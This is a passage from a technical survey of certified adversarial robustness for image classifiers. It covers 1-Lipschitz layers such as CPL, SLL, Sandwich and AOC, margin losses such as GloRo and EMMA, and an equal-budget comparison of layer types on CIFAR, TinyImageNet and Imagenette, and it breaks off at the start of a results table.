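The convex potential layer (CPL) is the residual layer from the previous section with the largest step size allowed there, so the same proof applies. It is named for the subtracted term, which is the gradient of a convex function. The paper compares CPL with SOC and Cayley layers, which it describes as the best earlier methods of this kind. Each CPL uses two convolutions, plus a power iteration that takes little compute to estimate ‖θ‖, and its Lipschitz bound is only as reliable as that estimate.

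Dividing by ‖θ‖² scales every filter's contribution by the same factor, so short filters can have little effect. Suppose θ has two perpendicular filters with lengths 3 and 0.3. Where both are active, the layer reverses the input's component along the longer filter but multiplies the component along the shorter one by 0.98.

*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) argues that the earlier 1-Lipschitz layers had such different derivations that it was difficult to analyse them together. From its unified framework comes the SLL layer (SDP-based Lipschitz layer, after semidefinite programming), which combines CPL's structure with AOL's rescaling:

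x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b).

In SLL, the filters are the columns of θ, and each has its own scale, so the layer can reverse the input along both filters in the example. If the filters are perpendicular, the layer's Jacobian at any input is a block reflector built from the filters active there, so the layer preserves gradient norms exactly. SLL is 1-Lipschitz for the same reason as CPL, because the rescaled matrix θD^(−1/2) has a norm of at most 1. It needs two convolutions and the AOL computation.

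The Sandwich layer of Wang and Manchester (2023) places the activation between two matrices and constrains them jointly:

√2 · AᵀΨ · ReLU(√2 · Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of learned positive numbers. A Cayley transform produces A and B together, so that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. When the input changes by δ, the output changes by 2AᵀSBδ, where S is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, and Ψ has cancelled out. To bound this, take vectors u and v of length 1 and let p = Au and q = Bv. Then

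2 · Σᵢ Sᵢpᵢqᵢ ≤ ½ · Σᵢ (pᵢ + qᵢ)² ≤ ½(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) = 1.

The matrix on either side of the activation may stretch its input as long as the two together do not.

The convolutional version of Sandwich takes four Fourier transforms per layer and has about twice as many parameters as other layers of the same width. The technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* also reports severely vanishing gradients, which is why the paper left Sandwich out of its comparison. In one small network, the gradient norm fell from 0.18 at the last layer to 0.0000003 at the first.

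The same appendix lists how many passes through CIFAR-10 each method completed in two hours on one A100 GPU. "Small" networks have 4 to 8 million parameters and "large" ones have 64 to 128 million, but BCOP networks have fewer at the same width.

| Layer | Works on | Padding | Passes, small | Passes, large | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | Kernel | Circular to be orthogonal | 125 | 24 | One convolution |
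| Cayley | Frequencies | Circular | 214 | 17 | Fourier transforms |
| SOC | Kernel | Zero or circular | 336 | 77 | Several convolutions |
| LOT | Frequencies | Circular | 68 | Not run | Fourier transforms |
| BRO | Frequencies | Circular | Not included | Not included | Fourier transforms |
| AOL | Kernel | Zero or circular | 763 | 83 | One convolution |
| CPL | Kernel | Zero or circular | 797 | 194 | Two convolutions |
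| SLL | Kernel | Zero or circular | 703 | 79 | Two convolutions |

The Cayley layer is faster than BCOP in small networks but slower in large ones, because it inverts a matrix at every frequency and the work per inversion grows with the cube of the number of channels.

### Strides, groups and transposed convolutions

Modern architectures often use convolutions that skip pixels, treat groups of channels separately or enlarge the image. Most of the layers above supported none of these directly. Rearranging 2 × 2 blocks into channels imitates a stride of 2, but a layer that keeps all the resulting channels has 16 times as many weights at each kernel position.

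Adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC), introduced in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, builds orthogonal convolutions with a stride by combining BCOP with RKO. When the stride equals the kernel size, a convolution is orthogonal if its reshaped kernel is orthogonal. AOC therefore applies a BCOP kernel with a stride of 1, followed by an RKO kernel whose size equals the desired stride, and merges the two into one kernel. For example, a 2 × 2 BCOP kernel and a 2 × 2 RKO kernel with a stride of 2 merge into a 3 × 3 kernel with a stride of 2. The merged kernel is orthogonal only if there are enough channels between the two parts.

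The other variants follow from having an explicit kernel:

- For a grouped convolution, AOC makes the kernel of each group orthogonal separately.
- A transposed convolution, which some networks use to enlarge images, uses the transpose of an orthogonal matrix, which is orthogonal too.
- A dilated convolution spreads the filter's weights apart. It acts as an ordinary convolution on several interleaved smaller images, so it also stays orthogonal.

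AOC is the default convolution in Orthogonium, a PyTorch library. Boissin and colleagues built the library because the published layers were scattered across many repositories, some years out of date. They report that on ImageNet, with batches of 256 images, AOC takes at most 1.13 times as long as an ordinary convolution. BCOP took more than three times as long in 2019, but on much smaller images. Building the kernel takes the same time for any image or batch size, so its share of the total time shrinks as these grow.

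The library also modifies the older layers. Its version of SOC computes the exponential once per update as a single, larger kernel. This speeds up the layer only to a limited extent, because graphics processors handle small kernels better, but training stores only one set of activations per layer instead of one per term of the series. The library also scales the kernel with AOL's bound, which cuts the number of terms from six to three or four. For SLL, it merges AOC kernels into the block so that the block can change the resolution and the number of channels. A planned version of Sandwich replaces the Fourier transforms with AOC kernels.

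Orthogonium has substitutes for standard components that break the 1-Lipschitz bound. Its substitute for batch normalisation subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. In place of a residual connection, users can take a weighted average of a block's input and output, or apply the block to half of the channels and leave the other half unchanged.

The library's tests compute the singular values of each layer and allow a maximum deviation from 1 that ranges from 0.0001 to 0.005, depending on the method. If every layer of a 20-layer network had singular values of 1.005, the network's Lipschitz constant could be 1.1 instead of 1.

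## GloRo networks and other losses that train for a certified radius

The layers in the previous section fix a network's Lipschitz constant L, but a 1-Lipschitz network can classify every training image correctly and still have its decision boundary right next to many of them. Training also has to push the boundary away from the images, as Brau and colleagues point out, and it does this through the loss function.

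Some losses, such as GloRo, include L, so training both reduces L and enlarges the margins. Others control only the margins, because they assume that the layers already guarantee L = 1.

### Lipschitz-margin training on a larger network

Lipschitz-margin training, published by Tsuzuku and colleagues in 2018, adds √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class, where c is the desired radius. To keep training stable, they raised c gradually over the first five epochs. They also multiplied the added amount by a factor that is 0 for a misclassified image and rises to 1 once the margin reaches √2 · c · L, so the network learns to classify an image correctly before it has to classify it robustly.

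They tested the method on SVHN with a 16-layer wide ResNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Each row is for one ℓ2 budget.

| ℓ2 budget | Lipschitz-margin training | Weight decay | Spectral norm penalty | Parseval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 96.38 | 98.31 | 98.27 | 98.30 |
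| 0.2 | 86.90 | 72.38 | 73.66 | 71.35 |
| 0.5 | 55.11 | 20.98 | 20.35 | 17.92 |
| 1.0 | 17.69 | 2.02 | 1.39 | 0.94 |

The Parseval and spectral norm penalties did about as well as weight decay. All the networks used batch normalisation, which cancels the effect of a penalty on the weights. Lipschitz-margin training includes the batch normalisation layers in its bound on the network's Lipschitz constant L, and it is the only one of the four methods that enlarges margins relative to L.

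The median certified radius was only about 0.029, even though more than half of the images withstood the attack at a radius of 0.5. Either the bound was at least 17 times too loose for a typical image, or the attack, which ran for 100 iterations without restarts, missed many adversarial examples.

### GloRo's extra class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the certificate into the network's output. A GloRo network has an extra class, "abstain", which wins whenever the prediction has no certificate at the chosen radius ε. If class j has the highest ordinary score, the abstain score is

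max over all other classes i of (sᵢ + ε · Kᵢⱼ),

where sᵢ is the score of class i, and Kᵢⱼ limits how fast the gap between classes i and j can close as the input moves. To compute Kᵢⱼ, take the distance between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer and multiply it by the Lipschitz bound for all the earlier layers. Tsuzuku and colleagues had already used these pairwise constants for certification. A simpler version adds √2 · L · ε to every rival, which is never less than ε · Kᵢⱼ if both use the same layer bounds.

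Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ship, and the earlier layers have a bound of 2. If the last layer's weight vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), its spectral norm is √2, so L is 2.83 and √2 · L is 4. At a radius of 0.141, an image with scores of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.4 gives the following values.

| Class | Score | K relative to cat | Score + ε · K | Score + √2 · L · ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.0 | – | – | – |
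| Dog | 2.5 | 2.83 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Ship | 2.4 | 4 | 2.96 | 2.96 |

The abstain score is 2.96, which is below 3.0, so the network predicts "cat" with a certificate. Ship determines the abstain score even though dog has the higher ordinary score, because the gap between cat and ship can close faster. With the simpler formula, the abstain score would be 3.06, and the network would abstain.

Training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with "abstain" as an extra class that is never correct. Cross-entropy gives each class a probability proportional to e^score, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. In the example, the three ordinary scores alone give cat a probability of 0.46 and a loss of 0.77. Adding the abstain class lowers the probability to 0.32 and raises the loss to 1.14. Training can reduce this loss by increasing cat's lead or by lowering the Lipschitz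 constants. If the bound for the earlier layers fell from 2 to 1 and the three ordinary scores stayed the same, the abstain score would be 2.70 and the loss 1.06.

Leino and colleagues got better results with a loss modelled on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that weighs accuracy against robustness. Their loss is the sum of the cross-entropy of the ordinary scores and λ times a measure of how much the abstain class changes the predicted probabilities.

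On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues' network had 77.0% clean accuracy, 69.2% accuracy under PGD attack and a CRA of 58.4% at radius 36/255, compared with a CRA of 38.1% for Lipschitz-margin training. They attribute part of the difference to the single extra class, since their loss does not penalise other classes whose decision boundaries are far away. But they took the comparison figures from other papers with different training set-ups, and they used MaxMin activations, which gave them several points more than ReLU. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took less than half a second, compared with over ten hours for randomised smoothing.

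### Between a penalty and a constraint

GloRo does not strictly constrain the weights, which can take any values. It also differs from an ordinary weight penalty, whose gradient does not depend on the images. In GloRo, the gradient of the loss with respect to Kᵢⱼ is ε times the probability of the abstain class, about 0.04 in the example. This gradient is large while many images lack certificates and shrinks as their margins grow beyond what certification requires.

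The overall scale of the scores is also unconstrained. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles every score and every Kᵢⱼ, so the certified radii stay the same, but the loss in the example falls from 1.14 to 0.96. A larger scale eventually lowers the loss for correctly classified images with a certificate and raises it for images without one, so training balances the two effects. The trained CIFAR-10 network had an upper bound of 15.8 on its Lipschitz constant, compared with 1 for a 1-Lipschitz network.

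Training also makes the bound tighter. The steepest slope that Leino and colleagues could find in this network was 11.0, or 70% of the bound. On TinyImageNet the corresponding share was 47%. If 11.0 were the true constant for the CIFAR-10 network, using it for certification would raise the CRA from 58% to 64%. During training, power iteration runs for only a few rounds per update, so the constant in the loss may be too low. The final certificate uses a bound that Leino and colleagues compute afterwards by running the iteration to convergence. (A later section covers a flaw that researchers found in GloRo's certifier.)

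The average slope around individual test images was only 3.7. Leino and colleagues proved that local constants have no advantage in principle over a global one, even though this small slope seems to favour certificates based on a local constant for each image. Suppose that local constants certify a two-class network at radius ε on a finite set of images. Any two of these images with different predictions must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise the point halfway between them would need two different labels. Some function with a global Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε therefore certifies the whole set at radius ε, as in Huster and colleagues' argument about well-separated classes, though training may not find this function.

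### LiResNet and the EMMA loss

A residual block adds its input to the output of a small network g, so the usual bound on its Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of g. This bound is exact only if the two terms reinforce each other. For example, if g multiplies its input by −0.5, the bound is 1.5 but the block's true constant is 0.5. The LiResNet architecture, introduced in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023), avoids this problem by using a single convolution as g. The block is then equivalent to one convolution with a modified kernel, so power iteration can estimate its norm directly. A MaxMin activation follows each block.

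With the tighter bound, LiResNet's CRA on CIFAR-10 rose with depth, from 65.5% at 6 blocks to 66.6% at 18, and stopped improving at about 30 blocks, with 66.9%. Conventional residual networks stayed at about 60%, while plain convolutional networks fell from 64.0% at 6 blocks to 59.2% at 12 and failed to train at 18.

The same paper introduced a new loss, efficient margin maximisation (EMMA). The abstain class responds only to the most threatening rival, and this rival may change from one epoch to the next. Early in training this happened for more than 30% of images on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, but for only about 10% on CIFAR-10. EMMA therefore raises the scores of all the rivals at once. If y is the correct class, the score of each rival i becomes

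sᵢ + rᵢ · Kᵢᵧ,

where rᵢ is the radius within which the image is already safe from class i, limited to between 0 and ε.

For the cat image, r is 0.5/2.83 = 0.177 for dog and 0.6/4 = 0.15 for ship. Both are below a training target of ε = 0.282, so EMMA raises both scores to 3.0 and the loss is log 3, or 1.10. Adding the full 0.282 · K would raise them to 3.30 and 3.53, for a loss of 1.40. The optimiser treats r as a constant, so it still pushes the tied scores apart and the Lipschitz constants down. If a rival scores higher than the correct class, its r is 0 and its score enters the loss unchanged, as in ordinary cross-entropy. Once an image is safe beyond ε, the added amount stops growing with the margin, and the loss shrinks towards zero.

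Apart from the pairwise treatment, this is close to the factor that Tsuzuku and colleagues had used to stabilise training. Hu and colleagues report, without giving figures, that a version of EMMA that always adds the full amount did worse overall and needed weaker data augmentation or a smaller training radius to avoid underfitting.

The next table compares EMMA with the TRADES-style loss. CRA is at radius 36/255, and all figures are in per cent.

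| Dataset and network | CRA, TRADES-style | CRA, EMMA | Clean, TRADES-style | Clean, EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain convolutional | 58.8 | 59.2 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LiResNet | 66.2 | 66.3 | 79.6 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-100, plain convolutional | 34.0 | 35.0 | 53.4 | 50.6 |
| CIFAR-100, LiResNet | 37.3 | 37.8 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| TinyImageNet, plain convolutional | 26.6 | 27.4 | 42.2 | 40.0 |
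| TinyImageNet, LiResNet | 28.8 | 30.0 | 45.8 | 43.6 |

EMMA improved CRA in every row, and the gain for LiResNet grew with the number of classes. But on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, EMMA cut clean accuracy by two to four points, more than it added to CRA. Some of the CRA gain on those two datasets may come from a different balance between accuracy and robustness, which a different λ in the TRADES-style loss might also have achieved.

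### Orthogonal dense layers on top of LiResNet

LiResNet stopped improving with depth before it could fit even the CIFAR-10 training set. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023; conference version 2024) looked for other ways to add capacity. Their network keeps GloRo's control of L for the convolutions and adds eight dense layers of 2,048 units each, made orthogonal by the Cholesky method. These CHORD (Cholesky-orthogonalised residual dense) layers orthogonalise I + V instead of V, where V holds the free parameters, which makes it easier to train many of them in a row.

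The table shows how CRA at 36/255 rose with each change.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Eight ordinary dense layers added | 73.4 | 43.6 |
| Existing dense layer made orthogonal | 74.5 | 44.9 |
| The eight new layers replaced by CHORD layers | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| Better use of generated images | 78.1 | 50.1 |

Hu and colleagues also compared GloRo's approach with strict constraints by varying only the dense layers of the final network. With ordinary dense layers, whose norms only the loss controls, CRA was 77.0% on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 78.1% and 50.1% for CHORD. On CIFAR-10 the ordinary layers still beat AOL, SLL and Sandwich layers, which scored 75.4% to 76.1%. The ordinary layers trained more slowly at first because they weren't constrained to be orthogonal. In large dense layers, power iteration also needs more rounds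 to give a reliable gradient. An orthogonal layer based on the matrix exponential did as well as CHORD, but took 51 seconds per epoch compared with CHORD's 32.

Generated images had a much larger effect than the choice of layer. On CIFAR-10, the final network had a CRA of 69.2% when trained only on real images, 75.4% with only generated images, and 78.1% with three generated images for every real one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the generated images help because they are easier to classify, which they infer from how quickly accuracy on these images rises during training. A network with a tightly controlled L uses much of its capacity to fit hard images near the decision boundary, which does little for robustness elsewhere. If they are right, a loss that concentrates on images that will never have a useful margin can waste capacity in the same way.

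### Dividing a classifier by its Lipschitz constant

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, in *Pay attention to your loss* (2022), dispute the common belief that 1-Lipschitz networks are less accurate because they can represent less. If a classifier g has Lipschitz constant L, then g/L is 1-Lipschitz and makes the same predictions, because dividing the scores by a positive number does not change which is highest. So for every ordinary classifier, there is a 1-Lipschitz function with the same accuracy. The constraint limits the slope of the scores but not the shape of the decision boundary. Dividing by L also leaves the certified radii unchanged, so it adds no robustness by itself.

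The theorem about GroupSort networks from an earlier section extends the argument from functions to networks, for two classes that are some distance apart. As a demonstration, Béthune and colleagues gave the CIFAR-100 training images random labels, which a network can only memorise. A 1-Lipschitz network reached 99.96% accuracy on these labels.

According to Béthune and colleagues, the poor accuracy of many 1-Lipschitz networks comes from the loss. For two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1 and a single score f, the cross-entropy loss is

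log(1 + e^(−τ · y · f)),

where τ is the temperature. (Here τ multiplies the score. Many other papers divide by the temperature instead.) An ordinary network can bring this loss as close to zero as it likes by scaling up its scores, and Béthune and colleagues prove that its Lipschitz constant then grows without limit. A 1-Lipschitz network can't do this, because its score cannot exceed the distance to the decision boundary. If that distance is 0.2, the loss is at least 0.60 at the usual setting of τ = 1, only a little below the 0.69 of a network that always outputs zero. At τ = 20 it can be as low as 0.02. Raising τ has the same effect as allowing a Lipschitz constant of τ.

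When τ is very small, the loss is almost linear in y · f, so minimising it maximises the average of y · f over the data, which Béthune and colleagues call the mean certifiable robustness. This average counts the certified radius as positive for correctly classified images and negative for misclassified ones. A classifier that maximises it can be inaccurate even when the classes do not overlap.

Suppose the inputs lie on a line. Class A has 90% of its inputs at position 0 and 10% at position 2, while class B has 10% at position 1 and 90% at position 3. The 1-Lipschitz score with the largest gap between the class averages falls steadily from left to right, and the gap is 2.6. But class A's inputs at 2 score lower than class B's inputs at 1, so no threshold classifies everything correctly. A zigzag score that alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 makes no mistakes, but its gap is only 1. Béthune and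 colleagues prove that in the worst case, the error of the score with the largest gap can come arbitrarily close to 50%.

At the other extreme, the most accurate classifier with the largest certificates is the signed distance to the ideal decision boundary, which nobody knows in practice. A high τ brings training accuracy closer to its maximum but risks overfitting.

### The pull on images that are already safe

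Because L limits how quickly the scores can change with the input, increasing one image's margin may limit how large other images' margins can be. A loss therefore has to stop rewarding larger margins at some point, and common losses differ in how abruptly they stop.

The hinge loss is max(0, m − y · f), where m is the required margin. Its gradient with respect to f has the same size for every image whose margin y · f is below m, and is zero for images above it. Béthune and colleagues also discuss the hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein (HKR) loss, which is α times the hinge loss minus y · f. Because of the second term, the loss keeps falling as an image's margin grows, even above m. Training mainly increases the average margin when α is small, and the loss behaves like the hinge loss when α is large.

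Prach and Lampert trained their AOL networks with a cross-entropy that has an offset as well as a temperature. The loss subtracts the offset from the correct class's score, so that class has to lead by more than the offset before the loss becomes small. This resembles Lipschitz-margin training with L fixed at 1. BRONet, the 2025 network built from BRO layers, uses the logit annealing loss. This loss keeps the offset and temperature and multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct class after both adjustments. As p approaches 1, the loss shrinks much faster than cross-entropy alone.

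For a two-class 1-Lipschitz network, the certified radius of a correctly classified image is the absolute value of its score. The next table shows the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the score at two radii, as a percentage of its size at the decision boundary. The settings are illustrative.

| Loss | Radius 0.2 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, τ = 1 | 90% | 54% |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 10 | 24% | 0.01% |
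| Cross-entropy, τ = 10, offset 0.2 | 57% | 0.04% |
| The same with annealing, β = 2 | 28% | Practically 0 |
| Hinge, m = 0.5 | 100% | 0 |
| HKR, m = 0.5, α = 10 | 100% | 9% |

At τ = 1, an image with a radius of 1, seven times the usual 36/255, is still pushed more than half as hard as an image on the boundary. Much of the training therefore goes into margins that do not count towards CRA at the usual radius. In a two-class problem, EMMA pushes equally hard on every correctly classified image up to the target radius, and beyond it the push fades gradually, as it does with cross-entropy.

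### Measured effects of the settings

On CIFAR-10, Béthune and colleagues trained small 1-Lipschitz networks with cross-entropy, hinge and HKR losses, and varied the parameters of each. With all three losses, settings that gave higher clean accuracy gave lower robust accuracy. When the parameters were tuned for accuracy, a small network reached 88.2% on unaltered images without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout. This is well above the 70 to 80% typical of certified networks at the time, but below the roughly 95% of the ordinary wide ResNets in earlier sections, so the experiment does not show that networks can meet the constraint in practice without losing accuracy.

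The loss may also explain part of the difference between published 1-Lipschitz networks. On CIFAR-10, large AOL networks and the largest CPL networks have almost the same CRA at 36/255 (64.0% and 64.4%). At 108/255, AOL has a higher CRA than CPL (49.0% against 33.0%), but its clean accuracy is lower (71.6% against 78.5%). One would expect this if AOL's loss favours larger margins, though the layers and network sizes also differ.

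A larger target radius lowers clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results for their network with CHORD layers at four radii, apparently training a separate network for each. Clean accuracy fell from 87.0% at radius 0.25 to 74.3% at 0.5 and 68.1% at 1.0, and CRA fell from 69.5% to 52.2% and 35.1%. On SVHN, Tsuzuku and colleagues raised c from 0.01 to 0.1 and changed the architecture slightly. The median certified radius rose from about 0.03 to over 0.08, and clean accuracy dropped from 96% to 86%.

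The training radius can differ from the test radius. Leino and colleagues trained their ReLU networks for a radius about 10% above the test radius on CIFAR-10 and 50% above it on MNIST, where the test radius was 0.3. They trained the corresponding MaxMin networks for the test radius itself. Hu and colleagues started training LiResNet with a radius of a tenth of the test radius, raised it to twice the test radius by the middle of training, and kept it there.

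Leino and colleagues also chose λ, the weight of the robustness term, separately for each dataset. It stayed at 1.2 on CIFAR-10 but rose from 1.2 to 10 during training on TinyImageNet. They tuned the settings one at a time instead of searching all the combinations, and acknowledge that better combinations may exist.

When generated images are available, training length may matter more than any of these choices. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) found that the number of epochs affected certified accuracy more consistently than any other hyperparameter it examined. It also recommends larger models and less regularisation, since the extra data leaves little risk of overfitting.

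## 1-Lipschitz layers compared under equal budgets

Papers that introduce a new layer usually report that it beats earlier ones. But the earlier results often come from papers that used different network sizes, losses and training times, so the improvement may not come from the layer itself. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) trained seven kinds of layer in one setup, each for the same number of GPU hours. SOC had the highest certified robust accuracy (CRA) on two of the four datasets, but CPL came close with much less computation. Differences between layers were even smaller in a later comparison that used a stronger training recipe.

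### One setup for seven layers

The comparison covers four orthogonal layers (BCOP, Cayley, SOC and LOT) and three that are 1-Lipschitz but not exactly orthogonal (AOL, CPL and SLL). All networks are stacks of convolutions with MaxMin activations and no batch normalisation. Prach and colleagues left out Parseval networks, which do not guarantee a 1-Lipschitz layer, and ECO, an orthogonal convolution whose published code produced layers with Lipschitz constants above 1.

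The comparison covered each layer in four network sizes: XS (1 to 2 million parameters), S (4 to 8 million), M (16 to 32 million) and L (64 to 128 million). The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes at 256 × 256 pixels. The six metrics were clean accuracy, certified robust accuracy (CRA) at radius 36/255, and the time and memory needed for training and for inference.

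Every network used the loss that Prach and Lampert designed for AOL, with an offset of about 0.4, twice the margin that a certificate at 36/255 requires. The extra margin was meant to help the certificates carry over to new images.

Prach and colleagues set training budgets of 2, 10 and 24 hours on one A100 GPU and measured each network's speed to calculate how many epochs would fit. On CIFAR-10, two hours allowed 522 epochs with a medium CPL network, 201 with SOC and 11 with LOT. According to the technical appendix, all the layers have similar expressive power and could reach similar accuracy if trained to convergence, but the loss falls too slowly for that to be practical. If so, the comparison mainly measures how quickly each layer learns.

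### The search for a learning rate and weight decay

Prach and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay separately for each combination of layer, size and dataset. They drew 16 random pairs, with learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1 and weight decay between about 0.000003 and 0.0003, and trained a network for two hours with each. They kept the pair with the highest CRA on a held-out tenth of the training images. The search took 32 GPU-hours per combination, more than the longest final training run.

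The chosen learning rates varied widely between layers and also changed with the dataset. On CIFAR-10, they ranged from 0.001 to 0.007 for BCOP and from 0.04 to 0.09 for SLL, so a single learning rate for all the layers would have put some at a disadvantage. On TinyImageNet, the rates for BCOP were all below 0.001. The large BCOP network used 0.0001, the lowest value allowed, so a wider search might have found a better rate.

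The 10-hour and 24-hour runs reused the settings from the two-hour search. This favours layers whose best settings do not depend on training time, and it may have caused the large BCOP network to fail on Imagenette. The search there had only 12 runs and selected a learning rate of 0.07 for this network, compared with 0.002 for the medium one. After 24 hours the large network's clean accuracy and CRA were both 9.8%, which is what a network that ignores its input would score. Two hours had allowed only 16 epochs, and if none of the 12 runs got above chance in that time, their results gave no useful basis for choosing a learning rate.

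### Speed and memory

A rough count of multiplications explains most of the differences in speed. For a layer with 64 channels and a 3 × 3 kernel, and a batch of 256 images of 32 × 32 pixels, an ordinary convolution needs about 9.7 billion multiplications. By the formulas in the paper, which include only the largest terms, AOL's rescaling adds about 21 million. A Cayley layer uses about 270 million to orthogonalise its weights, and LOT uses about 10.7 billion, more than the ordinary convolution itself. These weight computations take a larger share of the time in wider networks.

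Training a CPL network took slightly longer than training an ordinary one, although CPL applies two convolutions per layer. SOC, which applies five convolutions per layer during training, took about three times as long. AOL and SLL trained at close to ordinary speed in small networks but more slowly in large ones, while BCOP, Cayley and LOT were much slower.

LOT also ran into memory limits. In the example, its ten Newton steps store about 168 million intermediate numbers per layer, or roughly 0.7 gigabytes. A smaller batch does not reduce this amount, because it depends only on the weights and the image size. The large LOT network did not fit into 80 gigabytes of memory. Prach and colleagues made it fit by cutting the Newton steps to two, but its accuracy then fell so far behind that they left it out.

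At inference, AOL and BCOP were as fast as ordinary convolutions. CPL and Cayley were slower, with about the same speed, and LOT took about twice as long as Cayley. Only Cayley and LOT needed noticeably more inference memory than an ordinary convolution.

### Results after 24 hours

The table gives each layer's best CRA at 36/255, in per cent, with the network size in brackets. The clean accuracy is for the CIFAR-10 network in the next column.

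| Layer | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, CRA | CIFAR-100, CRA | TinyImageNet, CRA | Imagenette, CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 76.9 | 66.3 (M) | 34.9 (M) | 21.2 (M) | 78.4 (M) |
| CPL | 76.8 | 65.2 (L) | 33.2 (M) | 20.3 (M) | 82.4 (M) |
| LOT | 76.6 | 64.6 (S) | 32.5 (S) | 21.9 (S) | – |
| SLL | 75.3 | 62.8 (M) | 30.5 (S) | 18.8 (L) | 78.0 (M) |
| AOL | 73.7 | 61.5 (L) | 31.4 (M) | 21.0 (M) | 79.9 (M) |
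| BCOP | 74.6 | 61.5 (L) | 31.2 (M) | 17.2 (M) | 80.1 (M) |
| Cayley | 74.2 | 61.1 (S) | 30.5 (S, M) | 19.5 (S) | 75.8 (S) |

The ranking depends strongly on the dataset. SOC led on both CIFAR datasets, LOT on TinyImageNet and CPL on Imagenette. BCOP came last on TinyImageNet and second on Imagenette. AOL was near the bottom on CIFAR-10 but only 0.9 points behind the leader on TinyImageNet. The paper suggests that the number of classes may affect SLL's performance, but the datasets also differ in resolution and data augmentation.

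Prach and colleagues think CPL, BCOP and AOL did well on Imagenette partly because they work directly on the kernel, which takes relatively little computation when images are large. Larger images also make a fixed radius less demanding. An attacker who spreads a perturbation of size 36/255 evenly over all the pixel values can change each one by only about 0.08 of a brightness level on Imagenette, compared with 0.65 on CIFAR-10. The best CPL network lost only about four points between clean accuracy and CRA on Imagenette, compared with almost 12 on CIFAR-10, so the Imagenette results mostly reflect clean accuracy.

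Medium networks usually did best. Published results tend to improve with size, but under a time limit a larger network gets fewer epochs.

Based on all six metrics, Prach and colleagues recommend CPL in general, and especially for high-resolution images. They suggest SOC for users with ample computing resources and no tight limits on inference time, and AOL or BCOP where inference speed is crucial.

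### How the leader changes with time and size

The next table shows the layer with the highest CRA on CIFAR-10 for each size and budget.

| Network size | 2 hours | 10 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| XS | LOT, 59.6 | LOT, 62.7 | LOT, 63.4 |
| S | CPL, 61.1 | LOT, 62.3 | LOT, 64.6 |
| M | CPL, 61.6 | SOC, 66.0 | SOC, 66.3 |
| L | CPL, 59.1 | CPL, 64.5 | SOC, 65.4 |

CPL leads when training time is short and the network is not tiny, because it completes many epochs. With more time, slower layers catch up. The large SOC network improved from 46.2% after two hours to 65.4% after 24, and the large SLL network from 38.9% to 62.3%. These gains are several times larger than the 5.2-point gap between the best and worst layers in the 24-hour CIFAR-10 results. The effect was even greater on Imagenette, where the medium BCOP network's CRA rose from 15.6% after two hours to 80.1% after 24, moving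 it from last to second among the medium networks.

LOT's ranking depends on network size as much as on time. After 24 hours, it was the best layer in both smaller sizes but the worst in the medium size, with 58.7%. A user who needs a small network and can wait would therefore choose LOT, while one who wants the highest CRA would choose another layer.

### A possible explanation

Prach and colleagues propose that the most important property of a layer is how easily it can pass its input on unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC all compute the input plus a correction, so they can do this by making the correction small. AOL and LOT start training close to the identity. BCOP and Cayley have neither advantage. In the proposed mechanism, alternating MaxMin with layers far from the identity seems to reduce the variation between the activations for different images. This shrinks the differences between class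 scores, and therefore the certified radii.

According to the appendix, CPL, SLL and SOC divide by an upper bound on a norm. A loose bound shrinks the correction and moves the layer closer to the identity. A large training step that makes the bound loose therefore does little damage, which may be why these layers could use high learning rates.

The CIFAR results fit this grouping on average, but not for every layer, since LOT beat SLL on both datasets. On TinyImageNet, AOL and LOT together did better than CPL, SLL and SOC. The study did not vary the initialisation of any layer, which would have been the direct test. The results are more useful for ruling out vanishing gradients and slow training as explanations for poor results. Layers that are not exactly orthogonal showed no sign of vanishing gradients, and SOC and LOT were among the best despite training slowly.

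### Published leads and a shared recipe

The study compared seven layers available at the time, so it does not include BRO and AOC, both from 2025, or the convolution-free LipNeXt architecture from 2026. It also left out GloRo and did not test training with generated images.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, made two comparisons that cover some of these gaps. The first collects published results for networks trained without generated images. For the second, they trained LiResNet with their logit annealing loss and generated images, changing only the convolutional layers in the main part of the network. The table combines the two for CIFAR-10, with accuracies in per cent. "Lipschitz regularisation" is the GloRo approach, and "Cholesky" is the orthogonal layer based on the Cholesky factorisation.

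| Method | Published: parameters | Clean | CRA, 36/255 | CRA, 108/255 | Shared recipe: layers changed | Clean | CRA, 36/255 | CRA, 108/255 |
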